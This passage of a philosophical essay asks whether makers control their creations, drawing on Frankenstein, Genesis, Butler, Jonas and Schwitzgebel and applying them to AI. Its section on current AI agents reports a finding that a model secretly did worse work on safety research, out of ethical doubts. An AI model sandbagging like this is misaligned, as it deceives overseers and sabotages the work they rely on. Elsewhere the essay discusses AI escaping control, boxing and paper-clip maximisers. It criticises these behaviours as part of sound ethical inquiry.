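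Totschnig replies that a goal may change even if its wording stays the same. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make paper clips turns the whole universe into them. With no paper or people left, the machine would have to decide whether a bent wire still counts as a paper clip. Its answer will depend on its understanding of the world, which will change as it learns. Precise technical language would not prevent this, because technical terms rest on theories that may turn out to be false. A chemist today who received an old order to collect phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, would have to decide how to interpret it. An order to serve humanity is much vaguer. Totschnig also argues that a machine with general intelligence would know that goals need a justification, and would pursue only those that its own values justified.

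Totschnig's point about meaning is the stronger of the two. He treats this kind of reinterpretation as full autonomy for all practical purposes, which seems too generous, since someone who misreads an order has not given himself a law. But the person who gave the order may lose control either way. He considers his point about justification incontrovertible, but it depends on the assumption that a machine would stop pursuing a goal once it saw no justification for it, and many people keep smoking even though they see no justification for it.

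So if Bostrom's thesis is true, step 3 is not a logical truth. The thesis does not show that anyone knows how to build an intelligent and obedient machine, and it is equally consistent with the paper-clip machine.

Wiener's example suggests another argument, which does not depend on what the slave wants. An owner who asks a cleverer slave about every decision is hardly making the decisions, even if the slave is perfectly loyal. Similarly, someone who plays chess on a grandmaster's whispered advice can reject any move, but he does not know which ones to reject. The orthogonality thesis does not answer this argument, because the owner of a loyal slave still lacks the knowledge to judge the slave's advice.

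### Evidence from current AI agents

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. This is evidence of operational autonomy only, since people gave the models their tasks. It is also evidence of how much people could delegate to a machine, which may be more than they actually delegate. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, and a developer can make even a very capable agent ask for approval before each step.

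The same month, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. The model showed some independence by departing from what people had directed it to do, but the company could still retrain or withdraw it. Despite the ethical doubts, this seems a poor example of Kantian autonomy, because the model did not refuse openly, as the apprentice did over the cracked beam. By Hooker and Kim's test, secretly doing poor work resembles lying for convenience. It succeeds only while people assume that a worker is trying, and they would soon stop assuming it if everyone with a doubt did the same.

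## How far human making resembles divine creation

Writers on technology often hint that people should expect their creations to disobey them because God's creatures disobeyed him, but they seldom spell this argument out. It rests on a comparison that Brecka (2025) makes in *Creatures and creators*. If people made an artificial general intelligence, a new kind of rational creature, they would come perhaps as close as they ever could to God's position as creator. Getting from this comparison to the prediction of disobedience takes several more steps.

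1. God gave human beings powers of their own.
2. Human beings used those powers to disobey him.
3. People are now giving machines powers of their own.
4. People stand to their machines as God stands to people.
5. So people should expect their machines to disobey.

An atheist will reject the first two steps, because if nobody created humanity, then humanity never disobeyed its creator. On that view, Genesis is no better as evidence than the story of the golem. A believer can point to actual cases of disobedience, but they don't make it certain that a creation will disobey. In *Paradise Lost*, a third of the angels join Satan's rebellion, while the other two thirds, who had the same maker and the same freedom, stay loyal.

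"Powers of their own" is also vague. Ambrus (2019), in *Creators and Creatures*, points out that in Genesis God gives powers to much of creation. The earth brings forth plants and animals, and the sun and moon rule over the day and the night. Unlike Adam and Eve, none of these can understand an order and decide to ignore it, so none of them disobeys. AI systems already have powers a little like the earth's, since they produce things that nobody planned individually, but the argument works only if they have powers like Adam's.

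The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis approved, accepts that AI systems can learn, make certain choices autonomously and find solutions that their programmers did not foresee. It holds, however, that only human beings are moral agents, and that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that people assign them. It also warns that people may become less able to control AI models as the models learn more independently. These views are compatible, because a system can escape human control without being a moral agent. The claim about goals is harder to defend now that OpenAI has found one of its models secretly doing poor work on tasks people had given it.

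The worry that a machine will escape its makers' control depends little on whether people resemble God. Adam and Eve disobeyed because they understood the order, the serpent gave them a reason to break it, and nothing stopped them. A machine in that situation would be a worry even if its makers were nothing like God. The comparison is more useful for judging whether human makers are better or worse placed than God to keep control, which depends on how they differ from him.

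### How the makers differ

In traditional Christian doctrine, God created the world from nothing, so he chose even the properties of the dust from which he formed Adam. Human makers have to use materials they did not design, which makes them more like the Babylonian gods. In the epic *Enuma Elish*, as Ambrus recounts, the gods make humanity from the blood of Qingu, the chief plotter among their defeated enemies. Language models are also made from existing material, a vast quantity of human writing that includes lies, threats and many stories about robots that rebel. Makers who use existing materials should expect more surprises than a God who starts from nothing.

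Limited power and foresight also make control harder. But Adam's disobedience of a perfect creator doesn't show that the creatures of clumsy makers will surely disobey too. That would follow only if his disobedience was a failure of workmanship, and theologians usually say that God gave people freedom on purpose. Ambrus quotes the biblical scholar Terence Fretheim, who writes that God "leaves room for genuine decisions" by human beings.

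Most engineers do not want a machine that is free to refuse them. They give it enough autonomy to work without constant instructions, because customers will pay for that, and any further independence is usually an accident. Because engineers are not trying to produce a deliberate refusal like Adam's, one is less likely, but they may also be less prepared for it. God told Adam the penalty in advance and could enforce it, whereas an engineer may first learn of a machine's independence from the damage it causes.

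Brecka recommends checking whether our intuitions about God match our intuitions about human makers. Suppose an AI system emptied its users' bank accounts, and the company said it had considered the system's freedom too valuable to restrict. Few people would accept this excuse. Anyone who accepts it from God has to explain why his case is different. Perhaps freedom is valuable only in a being capable of love or moral choice, or perhaps a maker may take such a risk only if he can put everything right afterwards. If the second answer is correct, no company could use this excuse, whatever its machines were like.

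Genesis has one creator, whereas human makers are many and compete with each other. The Mesopotamian myths that Ambrus compares with Genesis are closer to this situation. In the *Atra-Hasis* epic, a group of gods revolt against their hard labour, and the gods create humans to do the work instead. The humans multiply, and their noise keeps the god Enlil awake. He sends a flood to destroy them, but another god, Enki, helps his favourite human survive. Some scholars have suggested that the noise was a protest against forced labour, but Ambrus thinks it is now clear that the noise came only from a growing population. If so, the humans caused trouble without disobeying anyone, and Enlil could not get rid of them because the gods disagreed.

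In another myth, Enki and the goddess Ninmah hold a contest while drinking to celebrate the creation of humanity. She makes seven people with various disabilities, and he finds employment for all of them. Then he makes a man so disabled that she does not know what to do with him. The gods behave rather like rival firms, each making things that someone else will have to deal with. Competition usually weakens control, because a maker who holds back cannot make the others do the same. But rivals sometimes expose each other's dangerous products, which a lone maker might hide.

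Christians also believe that God continuously sustains what he has made. A creature could not escape him in any final sense, because it would cease to exist without his support. Human makers die, resign or sell the company, and their products carry on without them. Frankenstein's creature, for example, outlives Victor. AI systems do need electricity and repairs, and the Vatican says that human labour sustains them. This gives whoever runs the computers a good deal of control, but that person could be a thief using a stolen copy of the system. Makers can also depend on what they have made. In *Atra-Hasis* the gods go hungry during the flood because they have drowned the people who fed them.

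Brecka adds that human makers, unlike God, are not perfectly good. In Genesis the disobedience is a fault because the order came from a good God. If a machine refused a murderer's order, it would be out of his control, but other people would be glad it refused. The maker's goodness has little effect on how likely a machine is to disobey, but it matters a great deal to whether people should object when it does.

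### The image of the maker

In Genesis, God makes human beings in his own image. The Vatican regards intelligence as an essential aspect of that image, and says that being made in God's image gives people a dignity that doesn't depend on what they can do. Ambrus connects the image with responsibility because, in the same passage, God gives the first couple dominion over other creatures, which Ambrus interprets as a duty of care. A machine could resemble its makers in some forms of intelligence without being responsible for anything. It would share their responsibility only if people put it in charge of something, and they might then find it hard to take back control.

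Wiener distinguished a pictorial image, such as a statue, from an operative image, which does what its original does, whether or not the two look alike. A chess program is an operative image of a chess player, though it has no hands or face. Wiener also argued that machines can make other machines in their own image, an ability people had thought only living things had. He warned against treating this as a complete model of divine creation. Machine reproduction still matters for control, because a fault in the first machine could pass to later machines that no human had made or examined.

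A language model learns from what people have written, so it may well pick up human faults. But the same writing also contains a great deal of obedience, such as soldiers' reports and clerks' letters. A being made in the image of God, who takes orders from nobody, might not want to take orders either. Human beings, however, take orders for much of the working day, and a machine made in their image might do so just as readily. The idea that machines are made in the human image therefore gives no particular reason to expect them to revolt.

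The likeness may also be incomplete. The Vatican calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity" and says it cannot currently replicate moral discernment. If that is right, a machine might imitate a salesman's persuasiveness but lack the conscience that restrains most salesmen. It could then be harder to control than a machine that resembled people more closely.

In discussing humanity's relationship with God, the Vatican compares AI with an idol, citing, among other passages, the story of the golden calf, which the Israelites make from their own jewellery and then worship. It thinks AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or at least seems to. It argues that people who look up to AI as something greater than themselves are worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work." The calf does nothing, and people can likewise give up control to something they made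 even if it has no wants of its own. The calf therefore seems a better biblical comparison than Adam for the case of someone who does whatever a chatbot advises.

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, holds that human makers can share in God's work of creation, but rejects the idea that what they make is a creature like Adam. According to Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, he told Catholic technologists in November 2025 that innovation can be "a form of participation in the divine act of creation". After publishing an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026, he told a meeting of AI researchers in Rome that October that machines are tools, not persons, and feel neither joy nor pain.

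Pope Leo XIV said in *Audience with members of the “Institut International des Sciences Administratives”* (2026) that the speed of AI innovation raises the question of whether people will be able to control these machines, or whether humanity may become a victim of its own inventions. He defended slower adoption in some cases and complained that states struggle to regulate the large companies that hold the technology. NDTV's *Pope Leo XIV Says AI Must Remain A Tool Under Human Supervision* (2026) quotes his view that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences people cannot adequately foresee or control. He also said that the future of AI is not predetermined.

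### Playing God

In a thirteenth-century text, a golem warned its makers that they risked taking God's place, which people now call playing God. Turing (1950) answered one version of this charge when he replied to what he called the theological objection. It holds that no machine can think, because thinking is a function of the immortal soul and God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines.

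Turing rejected the whole theological objection to thinking machines but tried to answer it in theological terms. He thought it restricted God's omnipotence. He accepted that God cannot make one equal to two, but argued that God could give a soul to an elephant, presumably along with a mutation that gave it a better brain, and could do the same for a machine. People who built such a machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children. Both would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing called this mere speculation, and recalled that people had once quoted the Bible against Copernicus.

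Turing's reply to the theological objection shows that God *could* give a machine a soul, but the objection was that God has not done so. A believer may think that scripture or the Church has settled the matter. *God, souls, and Turing* argues that the objection is much stronger than Turing and most later readers have supposed. Turing's point about usurpation is more convincing, because a believer who allows people to have children needs a reason other than usurpation to forbid them to build thinking machines. The point is not comforting, though, because if God supplies the soul, the engineers have built a machine for a soul they did not choose and know nothing about.

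Turing suspected that people liked the theological objection because they wanted to be superior to the rest of creation, and preferably *necessarily* superior, so that they could not lose their commanding position. He thought they needed consolation more than refutation. Even if the objection were sound, it would not make them safe, since the plague bacterium, which has no soul and cannot think, killed perhaps a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century.

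Some people use "playing God" to mean meddling with something one doesn't understand. This is a warning about risk, and it would be clearer if they said what might go wrong. Others mean doing something that God has reserved for himself. That would be wrong and not just risky, but they have to show that God did reserve it. This is difficult for a Catholic who agrees with Leo that inventors can participate in creation.

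An essay on *Frankenstein* in The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, argues for a third meaning. Its author complains that bioethicists regard the phrase as empty, and says Shelley's novel shows what it means. Victor builds a human being for his own glory. This is a sin against the creature, who comes into the world to be evaluated by a manufacturer rather than loved by parents. As he works, Victor is too busy dreaming of a new species to notice that he is making a person whose happiness will depend on him.

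If the creature had been handsome, contented and harmless, Victor would have endangered nobody, but he would still have made a person as a trophy. So the essay identifies a wrong that is separate from the risk. However, this wrong can be described without mentioning God, and the description fits only if the thing made is a person. If Leo is right that machines are tools, an engineer who builds one for his own glory is vain but does not wrong the machine.

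The essay in The New Atlantis also accuses people who play God of wanting too much control. Victor destroys the creature's companion because he fears for the human species, not because he has considered what she or the creature needs. The essay finds the same attitude in a proposal about mitochondrial replacement, a fertility technique that puts one woman's chromosomes into another woman's egg. Some people have suggested implanting only male embryos, because men do not pass on their mitochondria and so could not hand down the change. This would protect later generations, but mitochondrial disease affects boys more than girls, so the children would face a higher average risk. Because "playing God" can mean either recklessly losing control or having too much of it, the phrase is little help in deciding how much control makers should have.

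### Other models of making

The French sociologist Bruno Latour, whom The New Atlantis criticises, compares makers with parents. In "Love Your Monsters" (2012) he wrote that Victor Frankenstein's crime was abandoning his creature, and that people should care for their technologies as they do for their children. On this model, control is greatest at the beginning and shrinks as the child grows. Parents expect some disobedience, and most of them eventually want the child to be independent. They hope affection and good habits will replace orders.

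These hopes are reasonable partly because a small child can do only limited harm, and by the time she is strong enough to do more, she has had years of company and correction. She also inherits a human capacity for affection that her parents did not have to design. By contrast, a developer can copy a program thousands of times in an afternoon and give every copy access to a company's accounts. The comparison with parenthood is therefore reassuring only about machines that gain power slowly and respond to upbringing somewhat as children do.

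Evolution suggests a different pattern. Wiener described natural selection as a kind of learning by a whole species. It favoured people who left descendants, partly by giving them a desire for sex. Many of their descendants now satisfy this desire with contraception and have no children. They still have the desire, but it no longer has to lead to children. This is not disobedience, because natural selection never gave an order.

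In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to natural selection, because both favour whatever gets good results. If the comparison holds, a machine may behave well in conditions like those of its training and strangely when conditions change, without ever deciding to rebel. But engineers can notice mistakes, unlike natural selection, so dog breeding is a closer comparison in this respect. Breeders have produced mostly obedient animals by correcting their mistakes over many generations. Like the builders of steam boilers, though, they could recover from those mistakes because each one did limited damage.

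An author has the most control of all. Characters do nothing unless the author writes it down, though they may still surprise the author. Tolstoy liked to repeat a story that Pushkin had been astonished when Tatyana, the heroine of *Eugene Onegin*, got married. Pushkin could have crossed out the wedding at any time. In this model, a maker can be surprised without losing any control, which suits a God who sustains everything at every moment better than it suits most engineers. The model also fits a chatbot reasonably well as long as the chatbot only produces text for someone to read, since its developers can retrain it much as an author revises a chapter. But once a program can send emails and spend money, what it writes has consequences that its developers cannot undo.

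Comparing the maker to a parent, to evolution or to an author leads to predictions that an engineer can test without deciding whether people resemble God. The engineer can check whether the machine changes as it gains experience, whether it behaves differently outside its training conditions, and what its output can do before anyone reads it. The comparison with creation adds the question of whether the machine understands its orders and could come across a reason to break them.

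People who accept Genesis cannot consistently hold the comforting belief that a creature must obey its maker simply because he made it, since Adam and Eve disobeyed God. For everyone else, Genesis describes one way a made being might come to disobey. Whether a particular machine is likely to disobey depends on what it can understand, what it is trying to do and who can stop it.

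## What makers owe to what they make

If Victor Frankenstein's fault was making his creature, other makers should learn to leave some things unmade, but if it was abandoning the creature, they should learn to look after what they make. The critic Harold Bloom, whom Ambrus quotes, took the second view, blaming Victor's "failure to love" and not his ambition. Winner and Latour both applied the charge of neglect to technology in general, though Winner did not think care would always be enough.

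### Pride or neglect

Winner thought the novel was about the plight of things "created but not in a context of sufficient care". On his reading, the creature has the better argument when he and Victor meet on the glacier, because whoever brings something powerful into the world must also think about its place among people, and Victor has made no arrangements. Victor first believes he is making something perfect, and later that he has made a disaster he can do nothing about, and both beliefs give him an excuse to do no more work on it.

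Winner is a little too kind to the creature when he says that it caused a boy's death unintentionally. In the novel, the creature learns that the boy is a Frankenstein, calls him his first victim and exults over the body. Neglect may explain why the creature hates Victor's family, but it doesn't make the killing an accident.

According to Winner, people put a great deal of intelligence and concern into developing a technology, then stop paying attention once it works. He thought inventions appeal to people partly because they give their users a "license to forget". Someone who switches on a lamp wants light without having to think about power stations. This is harmless as long as somebody else is thinking about them, and cities pay engineers to do so. But the engineers' job is to keep the power on, and it may be nobody's job to ask how the technology is changing people's lives.

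Winner made some tentative proposals, which he admitted sounded utopian. He thought ordinary people should be able to understand the technologies that affect them and should help design them, and that engineers should prefer designs that people can change later. He also suggested that groups agree to give up the car, the television or the telephone for a time and observe what they miss before deciding whether to start using it again. He believed the decision to use a technology at all usually matters far more than how people use it, and he wanted people to recover the ability to refuse one.

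Forty years later, Winner argued in *Frankenstein* (Resilience, 2017) that people seek power first and recognise their responsibilities afterwards, if ever. A few months after Hiroshima, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the work on the atomic bomb, called it an evil thing by the standards of the world he grew up in. He still insisted that knowledge is good in itself, along with whatever power it brings. The critic Lewis Mumford replied that people should stop making the bomb and dismantle every one they had. He objected to the bomb itself, not to any neglect of it. Guards and locks may prevent an accident, but they don't change the bomb's purpose, which is to destroy cities.

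Winner also complained that hardly any of the prominent people who were then warning about AI wanted to halt it. Most of them wanted more money for AI research. (One organisation he had in mind, the Future of Life Institute, did call in 2023 for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems.)

### Whether care is enough

Latour (2012), in *Love Your Monsters*, accused environmentalists of neglecting technology much as Victor Frankenstein neglected his creature. Victor confesses to the pride of having made a monster, which hides his worse sin of having deserted it. In Latour's view, environmentalists similarly repent of technology and try to leave nature alone, when they should be dealing with what technology has done. He thought that unexpected consequences were normal and that makers had to keep attending to them. His example is the French national park, which has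 post offices and subsidised cows, and needs ever more detailed work to stay natural enough for tourists. He also denied that being a master frees anyone from his dependants. He cited the Christian God, who became so involved with his creation that he sent his Son to save it, and asked human makers to be as patient.

The Australian ethicist Clive Hamilton, in *Love Your Scapegoats*, answered by rewriting the plot of *Frankenstein*. In his version Victor is only a nervous assistant, and the real maker is his chemistry professor, Waldman. Waldman is delighted with the monster instead of running away from it, has more of them made, and uses them to gain power over the world. A maker can therefore be devoted to a technology and still do terrible harm with it. Hamilton thinks critics should direct their anger at a technology's owners, for example at Monsanto rather than at genetically modified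 food.

Hamilton also warns that care can come too late. It cannot revive the dead, and carbon dioxide disrupts the climate for thousands of years. People who trust that God, or some future engineer, will put everything right have a reason to be reckless now. Hamilton agrees with Latour that people cannot withdraw from technology, but he wants a pause so that they can learn to tell good inventions from bad ones.

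Latour did not mean that people should welcome every invention. When the "ecomodernists" who had published his essay issued a manifesto, Latour (2015) compared their programme to an electronic cigarette, which lets a smoker carry on much as before. But his advice is mainly about what to do after making something, and gives a maker little help in deciding whether to start. An article in The Conversation suggests that OpenAI, which Elon Musk helped to found to develop safer AI, is the sort of thing Latour had in mind. If so, care can easily become a reason to build, because a company cannot look after its own technology until it has made it.

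The New Atlantis objects that pride and neglect are not alternatives, because Victor's pride left him unable to care for the creature as a parent would. This is plausible about Victor, but plenty of people have children for vain reasons and become devoted parents. The essay's better argument does not depend on Victor's psychology. Experimental ways of making children, such as cloning, carry grave risks that nobody can fully know beforehand. Taking the child's interests seriously may therefore mean not using them, since affection after the birth will not cure a disease that the technique caused. Victor could have been wrong both to make the creature and to leave it, and staying would have avoided only the second fault.

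### Duties to the public

"Care" in this dispute covers duties to different parties. Ambrus says that Victor failed in his responsibility to the creature and in his responsibility for what it might do. A motorway has no feelings, so when Winner and Latour ask people to care for technology in general, that care benefits the people who live with the technology.

The New Atlantis quotes the political scientist David Guston, who compares Victor unfavourably with Rabbi Loew because Loew could at least switch off his golem. The New Atlantis replies that a kill switch makes sense for an engine but doesn't make anyone a better father. Both points are fair, because a kill switch protects the people around the creature but doesn't help the creature itself.

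In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) considered what makers owe the public, including people not yet born. He argued that older ethical systems dealt mostly with people close by because human actions did not reach much further, whereas modern technology can change the whole planet for centuries. In his view, responsibility grows with power, so people who can do more have a duty to find out more about what they are doing.

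CFC gases show how such a duty might grow. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as a coolant for refrigerators, and could hardly have guessed that they would damage the ozone layer. By the early 1970s, manufacturers were making hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year. By Jonas's standard, a firm releasing a gas on that scale should try hard to find out where it goes, even if nobody has complained. But it was two university chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who worked out the danger in 1974.

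But makers often cannot find out enough in time. For these cases Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), proposed giving the bad forecast more weight than the good one when the stakes are very high and the forecasts conflict. He gave several reasons. Technology takes large steps, so it leaves less room for mistakes than evolution, which proceeds by small ones. Like Collingridge, he argued that a new technology is much harder to reverse than to start. Finally, he thought that a man may bet his own savings but has no right to stake the existence of humanity on a chance of making life better, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

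Jonas would reject some gambles that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning accepts. Suppose a machine would certainly save 100,000 lives but had a one in 100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people on earth. The average loss is 8,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 lives, so someone who simply compares averages would build the machine. Jonas would refuse, even if it saved a million lives.

His critics reply that such a rule would also forbid useful inventions. Bertrand (2019) reports in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* that the historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson credits Jonas with the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a danger before scientists are certain of it. Latour recalls that when France put the principle into its constitution, opponents protested that nobody could innovate any more if they had to anticipate and answer for every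 risk.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the sharper objection that there is usually a bad forecast for doing nothing too. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks killed people in their homes. CFCs were popular because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. A regulator in 1930 who feared the worst from CFCs would have had to fear the worst from the old gases too, so he could not have used Jonas's rule to choose between them.

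This objection defeats the rule as general advice about inventions. It is much weaker if the rule covers only dangers to humanity as a whole, which is where Jonas's argument about gambling applies. Few inventions threaten everyone, and the old refrigerators did not. Even then, someone has to decide which disasters are plausible enough to count, since people can imagine almost any invention ending the world.

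Successful warnings also look like false alarms. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas as saying that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. That defense is fair to Molina and Rowland, whose warning led governments to restrict CFCs, but a crank whose predicted disaster never happens can use it too. People can tell the two apart by checking the reasoning while the danger is still a forecast, as other scientists did by looking for the predicted chemicals in the upper atmosphere.

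### Duties to the made thing

A maker can have duties *to* a machine only if the machine has interests of its own. If it does, the maker might owe something to the machine, or the machine to its maker. Brecka points out that theologians have defended both views in the case of God. Some say people owe God worship, obedience and gratitude because he made them, while others say that God, having made people, owes them love or rescue from evil. Brecka's advice to compare our intuitions about God with those about human makers applies to both views.

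Suppose an engineer built a rational machine and expected it to worship her. If this seems absurd, Brecka says, that is some evidence that people do not owe God worship merely because he made them. A believer can answer that God deserves worship because he is perfectly good, and the engineer is not. This reasonably explains the difference, but it means giving up the claim that making someone is enough to be owed their worship.

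If engineers must look after the welfare of a rational machine they have made, it becomes harder to explain why God lets people suffer. Brecka also considers reasoning from God to engineers. Some philosophers think God has no obligation to promote human welfare, and if that is because he is the creator, human creators would have no such obligation either. But the philosophers Brecka mentions base their view on God's perfection, so their reasoning doesn't apply to engineers, who aren't perfect.

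Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that people would owe some artificial beings more than they owe human strangers. These beings would be able to reason as people do and feel joy and suffering, which Schwitzgebel and Garza did not think any existing machine could do. They say it would be arbitrary to give such a being less consideration than a human without pointing to a relevant difference between them, and that neither being artificial nor owing one's existence to somebody is such a difference.

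Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine someone who builds a robot of this kind for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to maintain it. After a couple of years, he decides he would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, he calls it ungrateful, since it would have had no life without him. They compare him with a couple, Ana and Vijay, who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday so that they can afford a boat. The boy has had a happy life, and his parents would never have had him if they had known they must support him until he was eighteen, but nobody would accept this as an excuse.

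The story shows that giving someone life does not give the maker a right to take it back. It doesn't show that makers owe more than strangers do, because a stranger has no right to kill the boy either. The monthly payment is a better test of that. A stranger who declines to pay for the robot's upkeep seems no worse than someone who declines to give to charity. But its maker is the reason it exists and needs the money, so he cannot treat its need as someone else's misfortune.

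Schwitzgebel and Garza add that makers may choose both whether a being exists and what it is like. If makers can set its usual level of happiness, they are responsible if they set it low. The two philosophers also describe someone who runs a simulated world with conscious inhabitants and can send them disasters or raise their dead. This person would be a god to the inhabitants, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think she would have a god's duty to spare them needless suffering. Similar duties would pass to anyone who bought or adopted an artificial being. So the duty seems to come from taking charge of a dependent creature, which makers usually do, but others can too.

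How much a maker owes depends on what the creature is. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) write in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* that creators of artificial life may have duties like those of an owner to a pet or a parent to a child. A dog's owner must feed it and take it to the vet but, unlike a parent, does not have to prepare it for independence.

### Ownership by making

A manufacturer might object that whoever makes a thing owns it and can do what he likes with it. Brecka mentions a tradition, perhaps going back to John Locke, that bases God's authority on this kind of ownership. In the *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), Locke wrote that human beings are God's property because they are his workmanship.

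Locke denied that this makes children the property of their parents, because, he argued, parents do not make their children in the relevant sense. He challenged any father who thought otherwise to list the parts of his child's body and explain how they work. The engineers who train a neural network may not own it by this test, since they cannot explain most of what is inside it either.

If a couple somehow designed their daughter cell by cell, they could answer Locke's challenge, but she would still not belong to them. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that giving a humanlike machine fewer rights because the law treats it as property would be about as odious as human slavery. The comparison seems right, because a slaveholder's legal title never determined what he owed the people he held. A carpenter has a good claim to own a table he made, but only because the table has no claims of its own. For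 the same reason, the argument doesn't challenge a company's ownership of its software if Leo XIV is right that machines are only tools.

### Whether a maker who owes freedom must give up control

If a made being is a person and its makers owe it freedom, they may still have a duty to everyone else to keep it under control. In *We Shouldn't "Box" Superintelligent AIs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) discusses a proposal to test a very powerful AI inside an artificial environment, perhaps a simulated world that it mistakes for the real one, before releasing it. He accepts that this would probably reduce the risk to humanity, but argues that if the AI is a person, its makers would be deceiving and imprisoning someone who has done nothing wrong. He compares them with the producers in the film *The Truman Show*, who raise a man from birth on a television set without telling him.

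Schwitzgebel allows some exceptions, since governments may quarantine innocent people during a pandemic. He would permit boxing only to prevent very great harm, and would leave it to public agencies overseen by courts that take the AI's possible rights seriously. Otherwise, he thinks our artificial "children" will deserve full freedom, including the freedom to explore values that differ from ours.

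Readers of his blog replied that parenthood justifies more control than he allows. One observed that parents restrict small children all the time because they are not yet ready for the world. Another imagined a brilliant adult son who is obsessed with paper clips and has a 75% chance of plotting to kill almost everyone and cover the earth with factories. The reader thought the son's parents might be morally required to stop him.

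Both replies seem right, but neither justifies the kind of control an owner has. Parents must loosen restrictions as a child's judgement improves, and the police need evidence before they arrest a dangerous adult. Similarly, a maker could keep the means of stopping a free being but lose the right to use them for convenience, for example to save $10 a month.

This compromise works among human beings because no adult is strong enough to resist all the others. A superhuman being might be, and makers who set it free could not reverse that decision. In that case the duties do conflict, and the comparison with parents does not resolve the conflict, since no parent has ever had a child with that much power.

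Makers might try to avoid the problem by designing a person who wants to obey. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza are especially worried that people will create humanlike beings that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their makers. They think such beings should have self-respect. A defender could say that the design frustrates nobody's wishes, since the being never wanted anything else. The wrong must then be something else, most likely that the being would undervalue itself, giving up its life to spare someone a small expense. If so, milder designs may avoid the wrong. A conscientious new surgeon accepts supervision without thinking that her life is worth less than her patients', and a machine might likewise accept a period of testing without undervaluing itself.

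All of this assumes that makers know whether they have made a person. In *Humanlike*, Schwitzgebel expects that within five to thirty years people will create AI systems that might, but only might, deserve humanlike rights. Appearances will be a poor guide to which ones do. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a ship's passenger who rescues ASIMO, a cute walking robot built by Honda, while a human stranger drowns. Nearly everyone who meets Frankenstein's creature makes the opposite mistake. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend designing machines so that people's feelings about them match the machines' moral standing, and not making machines whose moral standing is unclear.

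A maker can avoid the conflict most easily before there is anything to control or set free. Schwitzgebel concludes that if people will not accept the risk of treating a superintelligent person properly, they should not create one. The public may lose whatever good that person would have done, but no one suffers by never having existed. Victor could still have chosen not to create when he began his first creature. By the time the creature asked him for a companion, he had to either leave the creature in misery or make another person who might be just as miserable, and perhaps dangerous. The New Atlantis points out that he would never have faced this choice if he had stayed with the first creature and found him a place among people.

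## Whether technology as a whole directs itself

Victor Frankenstein could have decided not to make his creature, but another student might have found the same method a few years later. People who think technology directs itself argue that someone was bound to find it, and that individual inventors can refuse but their refusals make little difference to where technology goes.

Critics often call the view that technology directs itself "technological determinism". The term covers two claims, that technology develops by its own logic and that it shapes society. Someone can hold either without the other. They might think, for example, that governments choose which technologies to develop, and that those technologies then transform society.

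### Butler's machines

Samuel Butler was a young sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*. He argued that machines descend from simpler machines, as animals do from simpler animals. The pocket watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He thought that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals.

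Selection of this kind requires only that makers copy earlier machines, that the copies vary a little, and that makers copy some versions more than others. The machines do not need to want anything. Suppose a country has two designs of pumping engine, with 100 engines of each. The first design burns less coal, so its numbers grow by 10% a year, while those of the second shrink by 5%. After twenty years there are about 673 engines of the first design and 36 of the second, and the first has gone from half of the total to 95%. Each mine owner only wanted to save coal, so the owners did not aim at this result either.

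Butler expanded the letter into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a traveller translates a treatise against machines. In *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise's author says he fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. In *The Machines*, he answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce. He argues that nobody denies that red clover has a reproductive system, even though it cannot reproduce without the bumblebee. The bee is part of that system, he says, and people are part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way. He adds that selection works on people too, because a manufacturer who doesn't improve his machines falls behind his competitors.

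Another objection is that a steam engine has no will of its own. The author replies in the last of the three chapters that the engine driver has hardly more. The driver can stop the train whenever he pleases, but because he depends on his employers for food and warmth, he will choose to stop only at the stations other people have fixed or when something blocks the line. The author then asks whether the people who drive the driver act freely. The traveller omits the argument that follows, calling it obscure. Critics of autonomous technology have been asking about the people who drive the driver ever since.

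Butler's comparison explains how machines can become better at spreading without trying to spread. But if people select machines for their usefulness, the process is more like pigeon breeding than evolution in the wild, and breeders have a fair amount of control over pigeons. Butler's case for lost control also depends on his claim that people can no longer do without machines. In his letter he called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already enslaved. But people can depend on something and still control it. Destroying all the world's wheat would cause a famine, yet farmers can still plant less of it next year.

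The Erewhonians rebel in a limited way by destroying every invention of the previous 271 years. They choose that cutoff after arguing for years about whether to save a mangle popular with washerwomen.

### Ellul's technique

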